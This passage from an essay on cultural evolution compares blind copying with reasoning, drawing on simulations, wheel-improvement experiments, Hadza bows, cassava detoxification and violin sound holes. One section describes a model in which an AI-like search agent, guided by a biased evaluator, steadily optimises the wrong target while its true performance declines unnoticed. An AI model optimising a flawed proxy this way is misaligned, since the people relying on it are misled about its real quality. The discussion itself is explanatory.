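When individuals copy selectively, it can be better if they don't revise what they copy. Miu and Morgan (2020), in *Cultural adaptation is maximised when intelligent individuals rarely think for themselves*, found this by simulating a task with ten steps and ten options per step, or ten billion possible procedures. Most options are worth little and a few are worth a lot.

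A step's payoff falls if its option number differs from that of either of the two steps before it. A difference of d multiplies the payoff by e^(−d²/2σ²), where the parameter σ sets how severe the penalty is. A difference of one leaves 98% of the payoff on an easy task (σ = 5), 61% on a moderate one (σ = 1) and almost nothing on a hard one (σ = 0.1).

The agents vary in foresight. Near-sighted agents choose each option by its own payoff, given the choices already made for the steps before it. Mid-sighted agents also consider the next step, and long-sighted agents the next two, so they can compare up to 1,000 combinations at once. The first generation in every population works out its procedures alone. For the next 59 generations, each population uses one of three methods:

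- **Refinement:** an agent copies the whole procedure of a randomly chosen agent, then uses its own foresight to improve individual steps.
- **Recombination:** an agent has several cultural parents and takes each step from one of them, favouring parents with higher total payoffs. It doesn't consider why any step works.
- **Both:** an agent recombines, then refines the result.

On easy tasks the methods did about equally well, though for long-sighted agents, combining reasoning with recombination was 2% better than recombination alone. On hard tasks, recombination alone was 12% better than using both, so agents did worse when they also reasoned about what they had inherited.

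The penalty helps explain why. Suppose an agent on a hard task uses option 3 for every step, although option 7 would give a far higher payoff if used throughout. Changing only step 5 to option 7 loses the payoff from steps 5, 6 and 7, so an agent who revises one step at a time will keep option 3. Populations that used both methods tended to settle on a single procedure, often with the same option at every step, even when better procedures existed.

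Recombination kept more variety, and that variety was useful. Miu and Morgan took the options still in circulation after 60 generations, shuffled them into 1,000 random procedures and measured their average payoff. This average was higher when the population had only recombined. Parents with higher payoffs had more influence at each step, so options that worked badly with the others gradually disappeared. Refinement kept introducing options that helped the agent who chose them but combined poorly with other agents' choices in the next generation.

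Intelligence was still necessary because recombination cannot create new options. Apart from copying errors, everything it combined came from the first generation, and populations with long-sighted founders ended up with the highest payoffs. When agents used both recombination and refinement, long-sighted ones did 55% better than near-sighted ones on hard tasks and 10% better on easy ones. Near-sighted populations improved most from their starting point but never caught up. Refinement also repaired some copying errors. When agents miscopied an average of one step in ten, payoffs fell sharply, especially in populations that only recombined.

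The comparison does not isolate the effect of selection. Refiners copy random agents, whereas recombiners favour successful ones, so the two methods differ in selection as well as in thought. Comparing recombination alone with both methods together is fairer, because both conditions include selection. But none of the three conditions has agents recombine without regard to payoff, so the results do not show how much of the benefit came from selection and how much from mixing.

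The simulation also favours selection because every agent perceives payoffs accurately and the task never changes. In Rogers' changing environment, a population that thought only in its first generation would eventually run out of suitable options. Miu and Morgan expect that a mixture of recombiners and refiners would do best, though they did not test one. They also mention an advertisement-design experiment by Ren and colleagues in which refinement beat recombination. The gains over individual learning were typically only about 10%, partly because the long-sighted agents started with such good solutions.

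### How fast a population adapts

Another way to compare selection with thought is to change the environment and see how long each takes to adapt. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) does this with a population that faces two kinds of season. For example, seeds might sprout early or late, and each year kills every seed that has the wrong timing. Let p be the probability that a year suits early sprouting, and f the fraction of a lineage's seeds that sprout early.

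A lineage grows fastest in the long run when f equals p. If every seed sprouts early, the first late year wipes the lineage out, even if such years are rare. For any other f, the expected loss in logarithmic growth per generation is

R = p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f)).

Lo and Zhao call this loss "growth regret". It is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Here it measures the growth a lineage loses by behaving as though the probabilities were f when they are p. A gambler who divides bets according to the wrong probabilities loses growth in the same way. Near the optimum, regret is roughly proportional to the square of the error, so halving the error cuts regret to about a quarter.

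In the main example, the probability of an early year rises permanently from 0.4 to 0.6. One individual in 10,000 already behaves in the way that is best for the new odds, and the rest still behave in the way that was best for the old odds. Their regret is 0.081, so they typically fall behind the adapted lineage by 7.8% per generation. The population can then adapt in three ways.

- **Darwinian:** each lineage keeps its behaviour, and the better one gradually replaces the other.
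- **Lamarckian:** the poorly adapted lineage also learns. In each generation it closes a fraction λ of the gap between its behaviour and the optimum, and its descendants inherit the improvement.
- **Agent-directed:** before that learning takes place, the agent generates n variants of its behaviour. Each variant closes a random fraction of the gap, up to a maximum ρ, and an evaluator keeps the one nearest the optimum. The agent chooses n.

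The last mechanism is a simplified version of programs such as AlphaEvolve, in which a language model proposes changes and a test selects among them. With λ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, Lo and Zhao's 200,000 simulated histories gave these average times:

| Mechanism | Generations to cut regret to 1% of its starting value | To 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | 145 | 160 |
| Lamarckian | 22 | 33 |
| Agent-directed, 1 variant | 6.2 | 9.0 |
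| Agent-directed, 2 variants | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Agent-directed, 10 variants | 3.9 | 5.2 |

Darwinian adaptation is slow mainly because the right behaviour is rare at first. With a growth advantage of 0.081, a lineage needs about 114 generations to go from one in 10,000 to half the population. If nobody has the right behaviour, it never spreads, since the model has no mutation. Learners do not have to wait for a rare lineage to take over. If they close 10% of the gap to the right behaviour each generation, 9.8% of it remains after 22 generations, and squaring that gives a regret of about 1%. Lo and Zhao disclose that they used ChatGPT and Claude for several of their derivations, but some of the results, including this one, are easy to check by hand.

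### When learning slows adaptation down

The ranking holds only if learning is effective enough. Lo and Zhao's condition is λ > 1 − e^(−Δ), where Δ is the regret of the unadapted lineage. In the example, the right-hand side is 0.078, which is the 7.8% by which that lineage falls behind each generation. Learning must therefore close the gap in behaviour faster than selection would remove the lineage that has it.

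Learning that falls short of this can be worse than no learning, even when every step of the reasoning is correct. When the learners close 1% of the gap per generation, the population takes 223 generations to cut regret to 1%, compared with 145 under selection alone. The slow learners improve enough to avoid being replaced by the lineage that already has the answer. As the two become more alike, selection between them weakens, and the population has to wait for the learners to finish.

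### What more variants add

Extra variants always speed up agent-directed adaptation in the model, by an amount that depends on ρ, the upper limit on the fraction of the gap that one variant can close. If ρ = 1, one variant can close almost the whole gap, and the adaptation rate (the long-run exponential rate at which regret declines) rises by 2(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n), or roughly 2 log n. Each doubling of the number of variants eventually adds about 1.39. If ρ is lower, the increase never exceeds −2 log(1 − ρ), however many variants the agent tries. For ρ = 0.5, that ceiling is 1.39, about what a single doubling eventually adds when ρ = 1.

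Most of the improvement in these results comes from guided variation rather than selection, because Lo and Zhao assume that every variant moves towards the optimum. Going from no variants to one cuts the number of generations from 22 to 6.2, even though the evaluator keeps a single variant automatically, so no selection takes place. Choosing the best of ten saves only another 2.3 generations. If a variant were equally likely to move towards the optimum or the same distance away from it, keeping a single one would leave the gap unchanged on average, and choosing among several would matter far more.

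The assumption also affects what counts as a hard problem. When each variant uses resources, Lo and Zhao find that an agent should try fewer of them on harder problems. If a variant uses 5% as many resources as a generation of learning and λ = 0.1, the number of variants that uses the fewest resources overall is nine at ρ = 1, five at ρ = 0.5 and three at ρ = 0.2. Miu and Morgan found selection most useful on hard tasks. The two results are compatible because the models define hard problems differently. In Lo and Zhao's model, an agent facing a hard problem can take only short steps, but always in the right direction. In Miu and Morgan's model, the changes that look best to an individual can lead to a dead end, and trying many combinations is a way to escape it.

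Cost matters less to an agent that wants speed and can test its variants in parallel, because extra variants add no time. Lo and Zhao's example is OpenAI's announcement in September 2026 that roughly 10,000 agents had produced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow, in about 88 hours. If the agent must test variants one at a time, the number that gives the fastest progress also minimises cost.

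### The wrong target

Lo and Zhao then give the agent a faulty evaluator. The true optimum is still 0.6, but the evaluator rewards behaviour close to a different value, which the agent's search and learning also target. Their theorem has three parts.

1. The agent approaches the wrong target exactly as fast as it would have approached the right one, and more variants still make it faster.
2. Its true regret does not disappear. It settles at the regret of the wrong target.
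3. Selection between lineages still depends on who actually survives and reproduces, so the lineage with the right behaviour eventually takes over. How quickly it does so depends on how much growth the wrong target costs.

The third part means that small errors last longest. The table applies Lo and Zhao's formula to three faulty targets, for an agent that starts at 0.4 with a regret of 0.081. The last column shows roughly how long the well-adapted lineage takes to grow from one in 10,000 to half the population, once the agent has settled on its target.

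| Evaluator's target | Agent's final regret | Generations until selection corrects the population |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 0.0002 | 44,000 |
| 0.50 | 0.020 | 457 |
| 0.20 | 0.382 | 24 |

With a target of 0.50, the agent improves, cutting its regret by three-quarters. But the correction takes about four times as long as it would have if the agent hadn't changed, because the agent is now a stronger competitor. With a target of 0.20, the agent's true performance gets worse throughout, while steadily improving according to its evaluator. More search makes this happen sooner.

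In the earlier calculation, with a correlation of 0.3, the evaluator's noise removed most of the benefit of selection, but the chosen tool was still better than average. An evaluator with a consistent bias, however, can make selection harmful, and adding more variants will not reveal the error, because the same evaluator judges them all.

Lo and Zhao point out that the agent never discovers its mistake. The population recovers because survival selects for the right behaviour independently of the agent's faulty evaluation. Recovery requires both this independence and some individuals who already have the right behaviour. If buyers chose among AI systems using the same flawed test that guided the systems' development, their choices would repeat the test's error.

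## Experiments on whether people must understand what they improve

Miu and Morgan could set their simulated agents' foresight to any level. Real people bring an unknown amount of understanding to a task, so an experimenter has to measure it or find a way to remove it. Several teams have tried this with the same task, in which a chain of people take turns improving a wheel that rolls down a sloping track.

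### The wheel in Lille

Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi published the first wheel experiment in 2019. They wanted to test the "cultural niche" hypothesis that tools such as bows and kayaks came from small improvements that people kept without knowing why they worked. The rival "cognitive niche" hypothesis is that such tools came from the human ability to plan and reason about causes.

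The wheel had four spokes, and a weight on each spoke could be set to any of 12 positions, which allows 20,736 arrangements. Students in Lille formed 14 chains of five. Each student had five tries to make the wheel cover a metre as fast as possible, and could see the previous student's last two arrangements and their speeds. Students earned more money for faster wheels. They also earned money from the next student's first two wheels, which gave them a reason to pass on good arrangements.

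A wheel with its weights close to the axle has a low moment of inertia, so it takes less force to set spinning. A wheel whose centre of mass sits above the axle and towards the downhill side gains extra speed at the start, because the heavy part falls as the wheel turns. These two aims conflict because moving a weight outwards to shift the centre of mass also raises the inertia.

After the five tries, each student looked at ten pairs of wheels and said which wheel in each pair would be faster, or that they would be equally fast. Half the pairs tested the effect of inertia and half the effect of the centre of mass.

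On their last try, the first students in the chains averaged 123.6 metres an hour and the fifth averaged 145.7, or about 29 and 25 seconds to travel one metre. Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* gives the maximum possible speed as 154 metres an hour, so the chains closed more than 70% of the gap between the first students' average and the maximum. Scores on the test barely changed, going from 4.60 to 4.47 out of ten.

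Derex told the magazine that the students "had no clue about why it works", but the results do not fully support this. Guessing among the three answers would get 3.3 right on average, and the students did better than chance on both kinds of question. The researchers also acknowledged that the students had not explored at random. Most of their wheels had the centre of mass in the middle or at the upper right, where it helps, and the researchers thought this had certainly sped up the improvement. Olivier Morin, who carried out the portrait study, similarly objected in Scientific American that imperfect understanding is still understanding and that "learners do not tinker at random".

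The students had some understanding of the wheel from the start, and although it did not improve, it guided the variations they tried throughout. Five people who each partly understand a wheel can improve it a lot if each begins where the last one stopped.

The measurement was also imprecise. The estimated change in understanding was −0.04 points per generation, with a 95% credible interval of −0.34 to 0.25. (Such an interval contains the true value with 95% probability, if the statistical model is right.) At the upper end, understanding would rise by one point out of ten over four handovers, so the experiment could have missed a modest improvement.

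In another 14 chains, students also wrote a short theory for the next person. Speeds rose at about the same rate as before. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, 15 received one about inertia, 17 one about the centre of mass, 6 one that covered both, and 18 something irrelevant. Students who read about inertia mostly built compact, balanced wheels. They then did better than others on the questions about inertia and worse on those about the centre of mass. Students who read about the centre of mass showed the reverse pattern. Inheriting a theory narrowed what students tried, and therefore what they could learn.

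### Repeating the experiment in Lyon and Gothenburg

François Osiurak and his colleagues in Lyon were writing an article in defence of technical reasoning when the Lille results appeared. They define technical reasoning as the ability to reason about the physical properties of objects and to apply what one learns in one situation to another. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, their account of what followed, describes a flaw they noticed in the Lille test, which was that one of the three answers, "no difference", was never correct. People who expected each answer to be correct equally often would have chosen it about a third of the time, so they could have scored no more than 6.7 out of ten. This would have made a real gain in understanding look about a third smaller than it was.

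The Lyon team built their own wheel, with a steel axle instead of the original's wooden one, and collected data for a month from February 2020. They wrote two tests of 24 questions, each with four possible answers, none of which was "no difference". They also added a control group who never worked with the wheel. Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues (2021) reported in *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture* that the wheel improved over the generations and that, this time, understanding rose with it.

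This contradicts the Lille finding that understanding stayed flat, but it doesn't establish that understanding produced the faster wheels. Later members of a chain spend their five tries on better wheels and may learn from those wheels what makes them better, in which case understanding would rise because the wheels had improved. The Lyon control group partly supports this reading. According to the later Gothenburg team, it showed that people who work with the wheel understand it better than people who don't, even when they inherit nothing.

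A follow-up, *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations*, proposes that reasoning also helps transmit designs, because people who receive incomplete information about a design can still work out a good one. If so, faithful transmission would partly be reconstruction, much as Sperber and his colleagues hold for culture in general.

Högberg, Lombard and colleagues repeated the experiment in Gothenburg with 90 people in 18 chains (*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, 2024). Everyone except the last person in each chain wrote a theory for the next person. Six chains followed the Lille rules. In another six, an experimenter asked people to explain their reasoning aloud while they worked. In the remaining six, people passed on their best two arrangements instead of their last two.

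Wheels became faster in all three conditions, by 0.87 metres an hour with each try. Högberg and colleagues used the ten Lille questions without the "no difference" option, and scores rose slightly. They also graded the written theories from 0 to 4, and the grades rose by 0.39 points per generation over the first four. People with better theories built faster wheels, but test scores predicted neither wheel speed nor theory quality. Högberg and colleagues concluded that the original test measured the wrong skill, because people practised building wheels and then had to compare pictures of them.

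If they are right, the flat line from Lille is weak evidence about the understanding that people used while building. But the theory grades also have weaknesses. Everyone after the first generation had read a predecessor's theory, and people can copy a good sentence with as little understanding as they need to copy a good wheel. The analysis also left out the fifth generation, whose theories got worse. Högberg and colleagues attribute the decline to a lack of motivation, since these people knew that nobody would read their theories.

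Chains that passed on their best arrangements did not end up clearly ahead of chains that passed on their last ones. With only six chains in each condition, a moderate advantage would have been hard to detect. People who know which tries they will hand over can also save their good arrangements for the end, so the Lille rules already allowed selection.

### Taking away anything to understand

All these experiments tested whether understanding rises with performance. Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex, in *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution of technology*, instead changed what there was to understand. The manuscript has been through journal review, since its acknowledgements include an editor and two anonymous reviewers. But it lists no journal or publication date, so its results are best treated as provisional.

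Two experiments used 900 people recruited online. Each experiment had three conditions, with 30 chains of five people in each condition. As in Lille, people had five tries and inherited two arrangements with their payoffs. Each try paid up to 40 pence.

- **Physical wheel:** people placed four weights on a simulated wheel and watched it roll.
- **Abstract sliders:** people set four sliders, with no mention of a wheel. Each setting paid exactly what the matching wheel would have paid, so they could still work out which changes helped.
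- **Random payoffs:** people saw the same sliders, but a computer had shuffled the payoffs among the 20,736 settings. A setting always paid the same amount within a chain, but told people nothing about any other setting.

The table gives the estimates in pence, with 95% credible intervals in brackets.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain per generation, random payoffs | 1.29 (0.60 to 1.98) | 0.97 (0.51 to 1.43) |
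| Gain per generation, abstract sliders | 1.61 (0.85 to 2.36) | 1.01 (0.42 to 1.63) |
| Gain per generation, physical wheel | 1.23 (0.50 to 1.95) | 0.74 (0.13 to 1.39) |
| Lead of abstract sliders over random payoffs | 10.95 (6.93 to 14.87) | 3.86 (1.83 to 5.95) |
| Growth of that lead per generation | 0.37 (−0.69 to 1.41) | 0.05 (−0.57 to 0.66) |
| Lead of physical wheel over abstract sliders | 1.05 (−1.73 to 3.85) | 0.43 (−1.79 to 2.60) |

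Payoffs rose across the generations even when they were random. Someone who inherits one setting that pays 12 pence and another that pays 20 can repeat the better one, try a few new ones, and pass on whichever pays most. Saral and colleagues take this result, along with interviews in which Hadza bow makers showed a limited grasp of what makes a bow efficient, as confirmation that improvement does not require causal reasoning. The result is hard to dispute on that narrow question.

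They call this condition "pure cultural transmission", which is slightly misleading. People chose which settings to keep by looking at each setting's payoff, so selection among settings seems the better description, although an analyst who counts people would record the whole gain as transmission.

### The problem with balanced wheels

Before Experiment 1, Saral and colleagues predicted that people whose task had a causal structure to understand would at first perform no better than the others, then increasingly outperform them. Instead, the first generation in both conditions with a causal structure already performed far better, earning more than twice the average payoff of all possible settings.

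The cause was a preference for symmetry. In all three conditions, people often began with balanced settings, in which opposite weights or sliders are equally far from the centre, although only one setting in 144 is balanced. Balanced wheels always rolled and earned 22.6 pence on average, while unbalanced wheels rolled only 32% of the time and earned 8.44 pence on average. With random payoffs, a balanced setting was worth no more than any other.

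This undermined both comparisons. People with abstract sliders may have beaten those with random payoffs without working anything out, because tidy settings happened to have high payoffs. The physical wheel may also have helped more than it seemed to. People who saw it could have chosen balance because they understood something about wheels, while people with abstract sliders made the same choice because it looked neat.

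For Experiment 2, Saral and colleagues recruited 450 new people, made the right-hand weight twice as heavy as the others and reversed the goal, so that people had to find the slowest wheel that would still reach the bottom. Balanced and unbalanced settings paid about the same on average, and the best ones were unbalanced. The head start disappeared, and the lead from having something to understand fell from about 11 pence to about 4, which was still clearly above zero.

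### How much the causal structure was worth

The second experiment gives a rough estimate of how much each part contributes. With random payoffs, a chain gained 0.97 pence per generation, so it would have needed about four handovers to gain the 3.86-pence lead of people with a causal structure. In Experiment 1, where symmetry inflated the lead, the same calculation gives between eight and nine handovers, more than the chains had.

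However, some of that lead may not come from reasoning. Shuffling the payoffs removes anything to understand, but it also removes the similarity between neighbouring settings. On the real wheel, moving one weight by one notch usually changes the speed only a little, unless the wheel stops rolling, so a person who blindly nudges a good inherited wheel has a fair chance of finding another good one. With random payoffs, a nudge is no better than a fresh guess. Saral and colleagues had no condition in which people or programs made blind nudges on the structured task, so they could not separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of this similarity. People facing random payoffs had also been told that settings and rewards were related, and may have wasted tries on patterns that did not exist.

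The researchers also conclude that the benefit of causal reasoning fades. In Experiment 2, the groups with a causal structure improved for about three generations and then levelled off. Their better settings lay in a region where many wheels failed to roll, and rough ideas about what helps did little to prevent these failures. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the data. In the table, however, the lead neither grew nor shrank reliably in either experiment.

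People who could watch the physical wheel did not do measurably better than people with unlabelled sliders. In *The cognitive reality of causal understanding*, Heyes asked Osiurak and his co-authors whether technical reasoning is a special way of thinking or just ordinary reasoning about physical objects, and found that their evidence did not settle the question. If people relied on a special faculty for mechanics, those who could watch the wheel should have done better.

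People who saw the physical wheel did use what they saw. On their first try in each experiment, more of them than of the people with sliders put the centre of mass on the side that helped. They then tried a wider range of wheels, but the people with sliders had found the same promising region by the end. The intervals are also wide enough that, in Experiment 2, the physical wheel could have added up to 2.6 pence, two-thirds of the lead from having a causal structure at all.

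### When an inherited theory gets in the way

Early aircraft gas turbine engineers fixed the blades too close to the disc that held them. Heat spread into the disc, so they had to make it from a dense, expensive and less reliable steel. Almost a decade passed before somebody solved the problem by moving the fixing point further away. *Social learning preserves both useful and useless theories by canalizing learners’ exploration* (Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to introduce an experiment on whether inherited ideas stop people from finding better ones.

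Another experiment with the real wheel in Lille tested 200 people. Everyone first chose an arrangement and wrote down a theory before seeing the wheel roll. Forty people then received no theory, and four other groups of 40 each received a different theory written by an earlier participant. One theory was correct, one covered only inertia, and one covered only the centre of mass. The fourth was misleading because it was based on keeping the horizontal weights closer to the axle than the vertical ones, which uses neither principle. After five tries with exact feedback, everyone chose a final arrangement for triple pay and wrote down a theory again.

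| Theory | Wrote it at the end after receiving it | Wrote it at the end after receiving no theory |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 45% | 0% |
| Inertia only | 63% | 43% |
| Centre of mass only | 45% | 18% |
| Misleading | 30% | 0% |

Reading a theory changed which wheels people tried, but not how many. People who read no theory made an average of 4.75 different wheels in five tries, and the other groups made about as many. Readers of the misleading theory made about twice as many balanced wheels as unbalanced ones, while readers of the correct theory made about three times as many unbalanced wheels as balanced ones. Both groups of readers therefore saw little of the evidence that might have corrected them.

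On the final wheel, people who had read the correct theory or the inertia theory did somewhat better than those who had read nothing, while people who had read the misleading theory did not do reliably worse. The misleading theory may have slowed improvement over the five tries, but the interval for the difference just includes zero. People who believed it could still pull all four weights inwards, which made a better wheel. The experiment gives good evidence that people can keep a wrong idea after seeing real results, and much weaker evidence that the wrong idea holds back their performance.

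The title's claim that social learning "preserves" theories is also based on a single handover. If every later reader kept a theory at the same rate and nobody rediscovered it, the correct theory would survive four handovers in about 4% of chains and the misleading one in less than 1%. A fifth of the people who received the correct theory wrote the inertia theory instead, which was also the theory people most often reached alone. Longer chains might well drift towards the inertia theory whatever they started with, which would make it an attractor in the sense used by Sperber and his colleagues.

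Still, nobody in the group without a theory worked out the correct one, while almost half of those who received the correct theory could state it at the end. Copying keeps some learners on a poor idea and gives others a good one they would not have found in five tries.

### Chains and persistent individuals

A chain that improves over five generations may still do worse than one person who keeps working at the task. In *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution*, Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024) compared the two with a computer game in which players combine simple items into tools and use the tools to make totem poles. The experiment involved 570 students at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Some worked in chains of four, with 25 minutes each and a record of the previous person's successful recipes. Others worked alone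 for four sessions of 25 minutes on separate days, with their own record.

The people who worked alone did much better. By the last session they needed 3.2 minutes to rebuild the tools they had already discovered, while members of chains needed 8.7 minutes to rebuild somebody else's. That left 87% of the session for new discoveries for people working alone and 65% for members of chains. The record also listed only successes, so members of chains could not see which of their predecessors' combinations had failed.

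Boyd had told Scientific American that in an earlier experiment with totem poles, people with social input increasingly outdid those without it as the task became more complicated. The later result does not contradict this, but it shows that the conclusion depends heavily on what is compared. In *Cumulative Culture*, Derex (2026) defines the term as the improvement of cultural traits through innovations that accumulate across individuals and generations. The Wisconsin chains meet that definition because their scores rose, even though a single person with the same total time would have scored higher.

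Derex and colleagues doubt that equal time makes the comparison fair. A person who works alone for four sessions gets four times as much practice as any member of a chain, and real traditions such as boat design last for centuries, longer than any individual could work on them. The wheel experiments have the same limitation, since one person with 25 tries at random payoffs could have kept the best setting just as a chain of five did, without having to pass anything on.

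### Short chains, few parameters and exact feedback

The chains also left little room for selection, because each newcomer in Saral's experiments saw only two settings from one predecessor, and the 30 chains in a condition had no contact with each other. If newcomers could have looked across all 30 and taken the best setting, a lucky find would have spread to everyone, and a chain whose latest member did badly could have recovered. Saral and colleagues point out that keeping chance improvements depends heavily on how many people take part and how well connected they are. Their estimate of what a chain gains without reasoning may therefore be well below what a population would gain.

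A wheel with four weights is also a simple tool. The Lille team considered this a conservative choice, reasoning that if people can't fully understand a wheel governed by two properties, they will understand a bow even less. But more complex tools are also harder to improve by blind search. With eight weights, there would be about 430 million arrangements, and 25 tries would cover almost none of them. The wheel experiments don't show whether added complexity would hinder understanding or blind search more. The task also had a fixed best answer. Participants couldn't add a fifth spoke or borrow a part from another machine, and such inventions may demand more reasoning than adjustments do.

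Exact feedback also made selection easier. Suppose instead that two settings truly differ by one penny, about what a chain gained per generation, and each result carries a random error with a standard deviation of five pence. The better setting would score higher only 56% of the time. People who kept whichever setting scored higher would make slow progress. A correct theory would give people a reason to distrust misleading results, but people with a wrong theory could use it to explain away the evidence against it.

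The participants were mostly students or online workers who chose positions on a screen. Some in Gothenburg did not at first notice the physical wheel in front of them. Högberg and colleagues contrast these participants with hunters who handle bows from childhood, and suspect that the experiments reveal more about educated Westerners than about human prehistory. Heyes gives a similar warning about the opposing side's evidence. Children in Vanuatu copy the useless steps in a procedure more faithfully than American children do, so the balance between copying and reasoning may vary between societies.

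Finally, the task did not change within a chain. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that copying without knowing the reasons works while conditions stay the same, and that understanding becomes valuable when materials run out or an old tool has to do a new job. Saral and colleagues came close to testing this when they reversed the goal from a fast wheel to a slow one, but they gave the slow wheel to new people who had inherited nothing from the fast one. If they had reversed the goal halfway along a chain, people who understood inertia could have moved the weights outwards at once, while people who had only kept what worked would have had to start searching again.

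## Field studies of tools and food customs

People who make their own hunting bows or remove the poison from their own food have much more experience with the task, and much more to lose, than students who adjust a wheel a few times. Researchers can also ask them what they understand about their methods. When the makers are dead, researchers can only measure what they left behind.

### Hadza bow makers

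The Hadza are hunter-gatherers in north-central Tanzania. Over 95% of Hadza men own a bow, and hunters get most of their meat with one. Jacob Harris and Brian Wood lived and worked among the Hadza for several months, and in 2021 they and Robert Boyd published a study in *Current Biology* on what Hadza bow makers know. According to Arizona State University's *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021), they interviewed 64 highly skilled makers aged 15 to 77 from five camps.

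Each question was about how a small change to a bow would affect the arrow's speed or the noise of the shot. One was whether a stronger pull would make the arrow faster, slower or neither. Another was the same question about a change in brace height, the distance from the string to the inside of the bow. The effect of a stronger pull is easy to guess, since a bow that is harder to draw stores more energy, but the effect of brace height is less obvious. The string pushes the arrow only until it returns to its resting position, so a greater brace height shortens the push and tends to slow the arrow.

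Harris and his colleagues compared the answers with the findings of engineers and experimenters. The makers understood only some of the trade-offs, and some design choices seemed to follow custom rather than performance. The researchers found no evidence that some makers knew significantly more than others, or that older makers knew more than younger ones. A commentary in the same journal, *Cultural evolution* (2021), took the results to suggest that sophisticated technology can evolve without complete causal understanding.

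Harris said that the cultural and cognitive niche hypotheses need not exclude each other, and that makers were more likely to have causal knowledge of some parts of the technology than of others. Boyd suggested that people's reliance on cumulative culture, rather than individual expertise, probably has deep evolutionary roots. The interviews support Boyd's suggestion only indirectly, because they show that people can reproduce a good bow with partial understanding but do not record anyone improving one. Whoever first settled on the Hadza brace height may have understood it well, or may have tried several heights and kept the one that worked best.

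The finding about age is also weaker than it sounds. Wood says that boys begin making bows as young as three, so a 15-year-old may already have 12 years of practice and have learned all he can from it. With 64 people, a standard test would miss a true correlation of 0.2 between age and knowledge about two times in three.

### The chemistry of cassava

Cassava, or manioc, is a starchy root that can release cyanide. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), Joseph Henrich describes how Tukanoan women in the Amazon spend about a quarter of their day detoxifying it. This is his leading example of a custom that works even though the people who follow it don't fully understand why.

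Cassava cells store the compound linamarin in inner compartments and the enzyme linamarase in their walls. Grating the root breaks the cells and mixes the two. *Konzo*, a review of a paralysing disease linked to cassava, explains that the enzyme helps turn linamarin into acetone cyanohydrin, which then splits into acetone and hydrogen cyanide. This split happens spontaneously above 35°C or above pH 5, and a second enzyme can also cause it. Hydrogen cyanide evaporates easily, so much of it can then escape.

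Heat disables the enzymes, so a cook has to let them finish before heating fresh roots. *Evaluation of the health risks related to the presence of cyanogenic glycosides* reports that boiling, steaming, baking or frying whole roots or chips usually leaves half or more of the cyanide. Acidity can also slow the removal of cyanide. In gari, a common cassava product, acetone cyanohydrin is quite stable at pH 4.2 and 50°C, and even at 100°C it disappears only slowly.

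### What cassava cooks can notice

A large dose of cyanide makes people ill soon enough that they can connect the illness with a meal. *Outbreak of Cyanide Poisoning Caused by Consumption of Cassava Flour*, an investigation of cases in Uganda in 2017, reports that symptoms typically start four to six hours after eating. The patients' symptoms included dizziness and vomiting. Small doses over a long period can instead cause goitre or nerve damage, which are hard to connect with a particular meal.

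Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of people who use the full method develop a chronic illness, compared with 6% of those who skip the last step. A researcher would need about 370 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, so no cook could learn of it by watching her neighbours. Henrich adds that where the method works, people rarely see any poisoning, so they have little evidence that they need it. He concludes that natural selection favoured people who often trusted inherited custom over their own intuitions and experience.

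Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, accept that Tukanoans do not know the chemistry, but they doubt that cooks act on faith. The early, laborious steps have obvious benefits because they make the root less bitter and prevent immediate sickness. It is less obvious why people then leave the fibre and starch to sit for a few days, which removes the last of the cyanide. Mercier and Morin emailed Darna Dufour, the anthropologist whose measurements Henrich had used. She replied that the delay gives the bread a sourdough taste and a texture that people prefer, and that people often commented on how well a woman made bread. She called the last steps "costly in time, but not effort".

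This undermines the claim that nobody has a perceptible reason to wait, but it does not show that cooks know how waiting affects the cyanide. Cooks who keep the tastier method are selecting by results, with safer food as a by-product, which makes cassava a case of Singh's subjective selection.

The evidence on taste is also incomplete. Dufour described a "strong cultural preference" for the sour bread, but Mercier and Morin concede that people may have acquired this preference because everyone around them already made bread that way. They propose giving both kinds of bread to people from several cultures. If people everywhere preferred the bread that had been left to sit, there would be less reason to attribute the preference to conformity.

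Taste can protect people only to the extent that it indicates how much cyanide remains. Bitterness is a useful guide because the steps that remove most of the poison also make cassava less bitter. Sourness is a less direct guide because it shows that the dough has had time to ferment, but the gari measurements suggest that acid slows the final release of cyanide. If a cook found a quicker way to sour the dough, the food might taste the same but be less safe.

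### Violin sound holes

Many instruments by the violin makers of Cremona survive, though the makers can no longer be interviewed. Air moving in and out of a violin's sound holes makes the body resonate, much as a bottle hums when someone blows across its neck. In *The evolution of air resonance power efficiency in the violin*, Nia, Jain and colleagues (2015) examined how the shape of the holes affected this resonance. *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection* puts their sample at 470 violins.

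The violin's medieval ancestors had round holes. Over the centuries, makers moved to semicircles, then c-shapes and finally the f-shape. MIT's *Power Efficiency in the Violin* recounts that the perimeter of the holes grew while their open area shrank. Since the middle of a round hole contributes little to the sound, the change roughly doubled the power efficiency of the air resonance. Over the next two centuries, f-holes from the Amati, Stradivari and Guarneri workshops grew about 30% longer, which raised the power by roughly another 60%.

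Nia and colleagues then asked whether copying errors could have produced the longer holes. Nicholas Makris, one of the researchers, told MIT News that a maker using a knife to copy his last sound hole in thin wood will always be off by about 2%. The team concluded that the historical changes were slow enough to have come from such errors, with makers then favouring the more powerful instruments.

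A rough calculation shows why this is plausible. It rests on the assumptions that the 2% is the standard deviation of a maker's errors and that, in each round, makers produce several violins and copy the hole of the one that sounds best. In the third row of the table, the assumed correlation between their judgement of sound and hole length is only 0.3.

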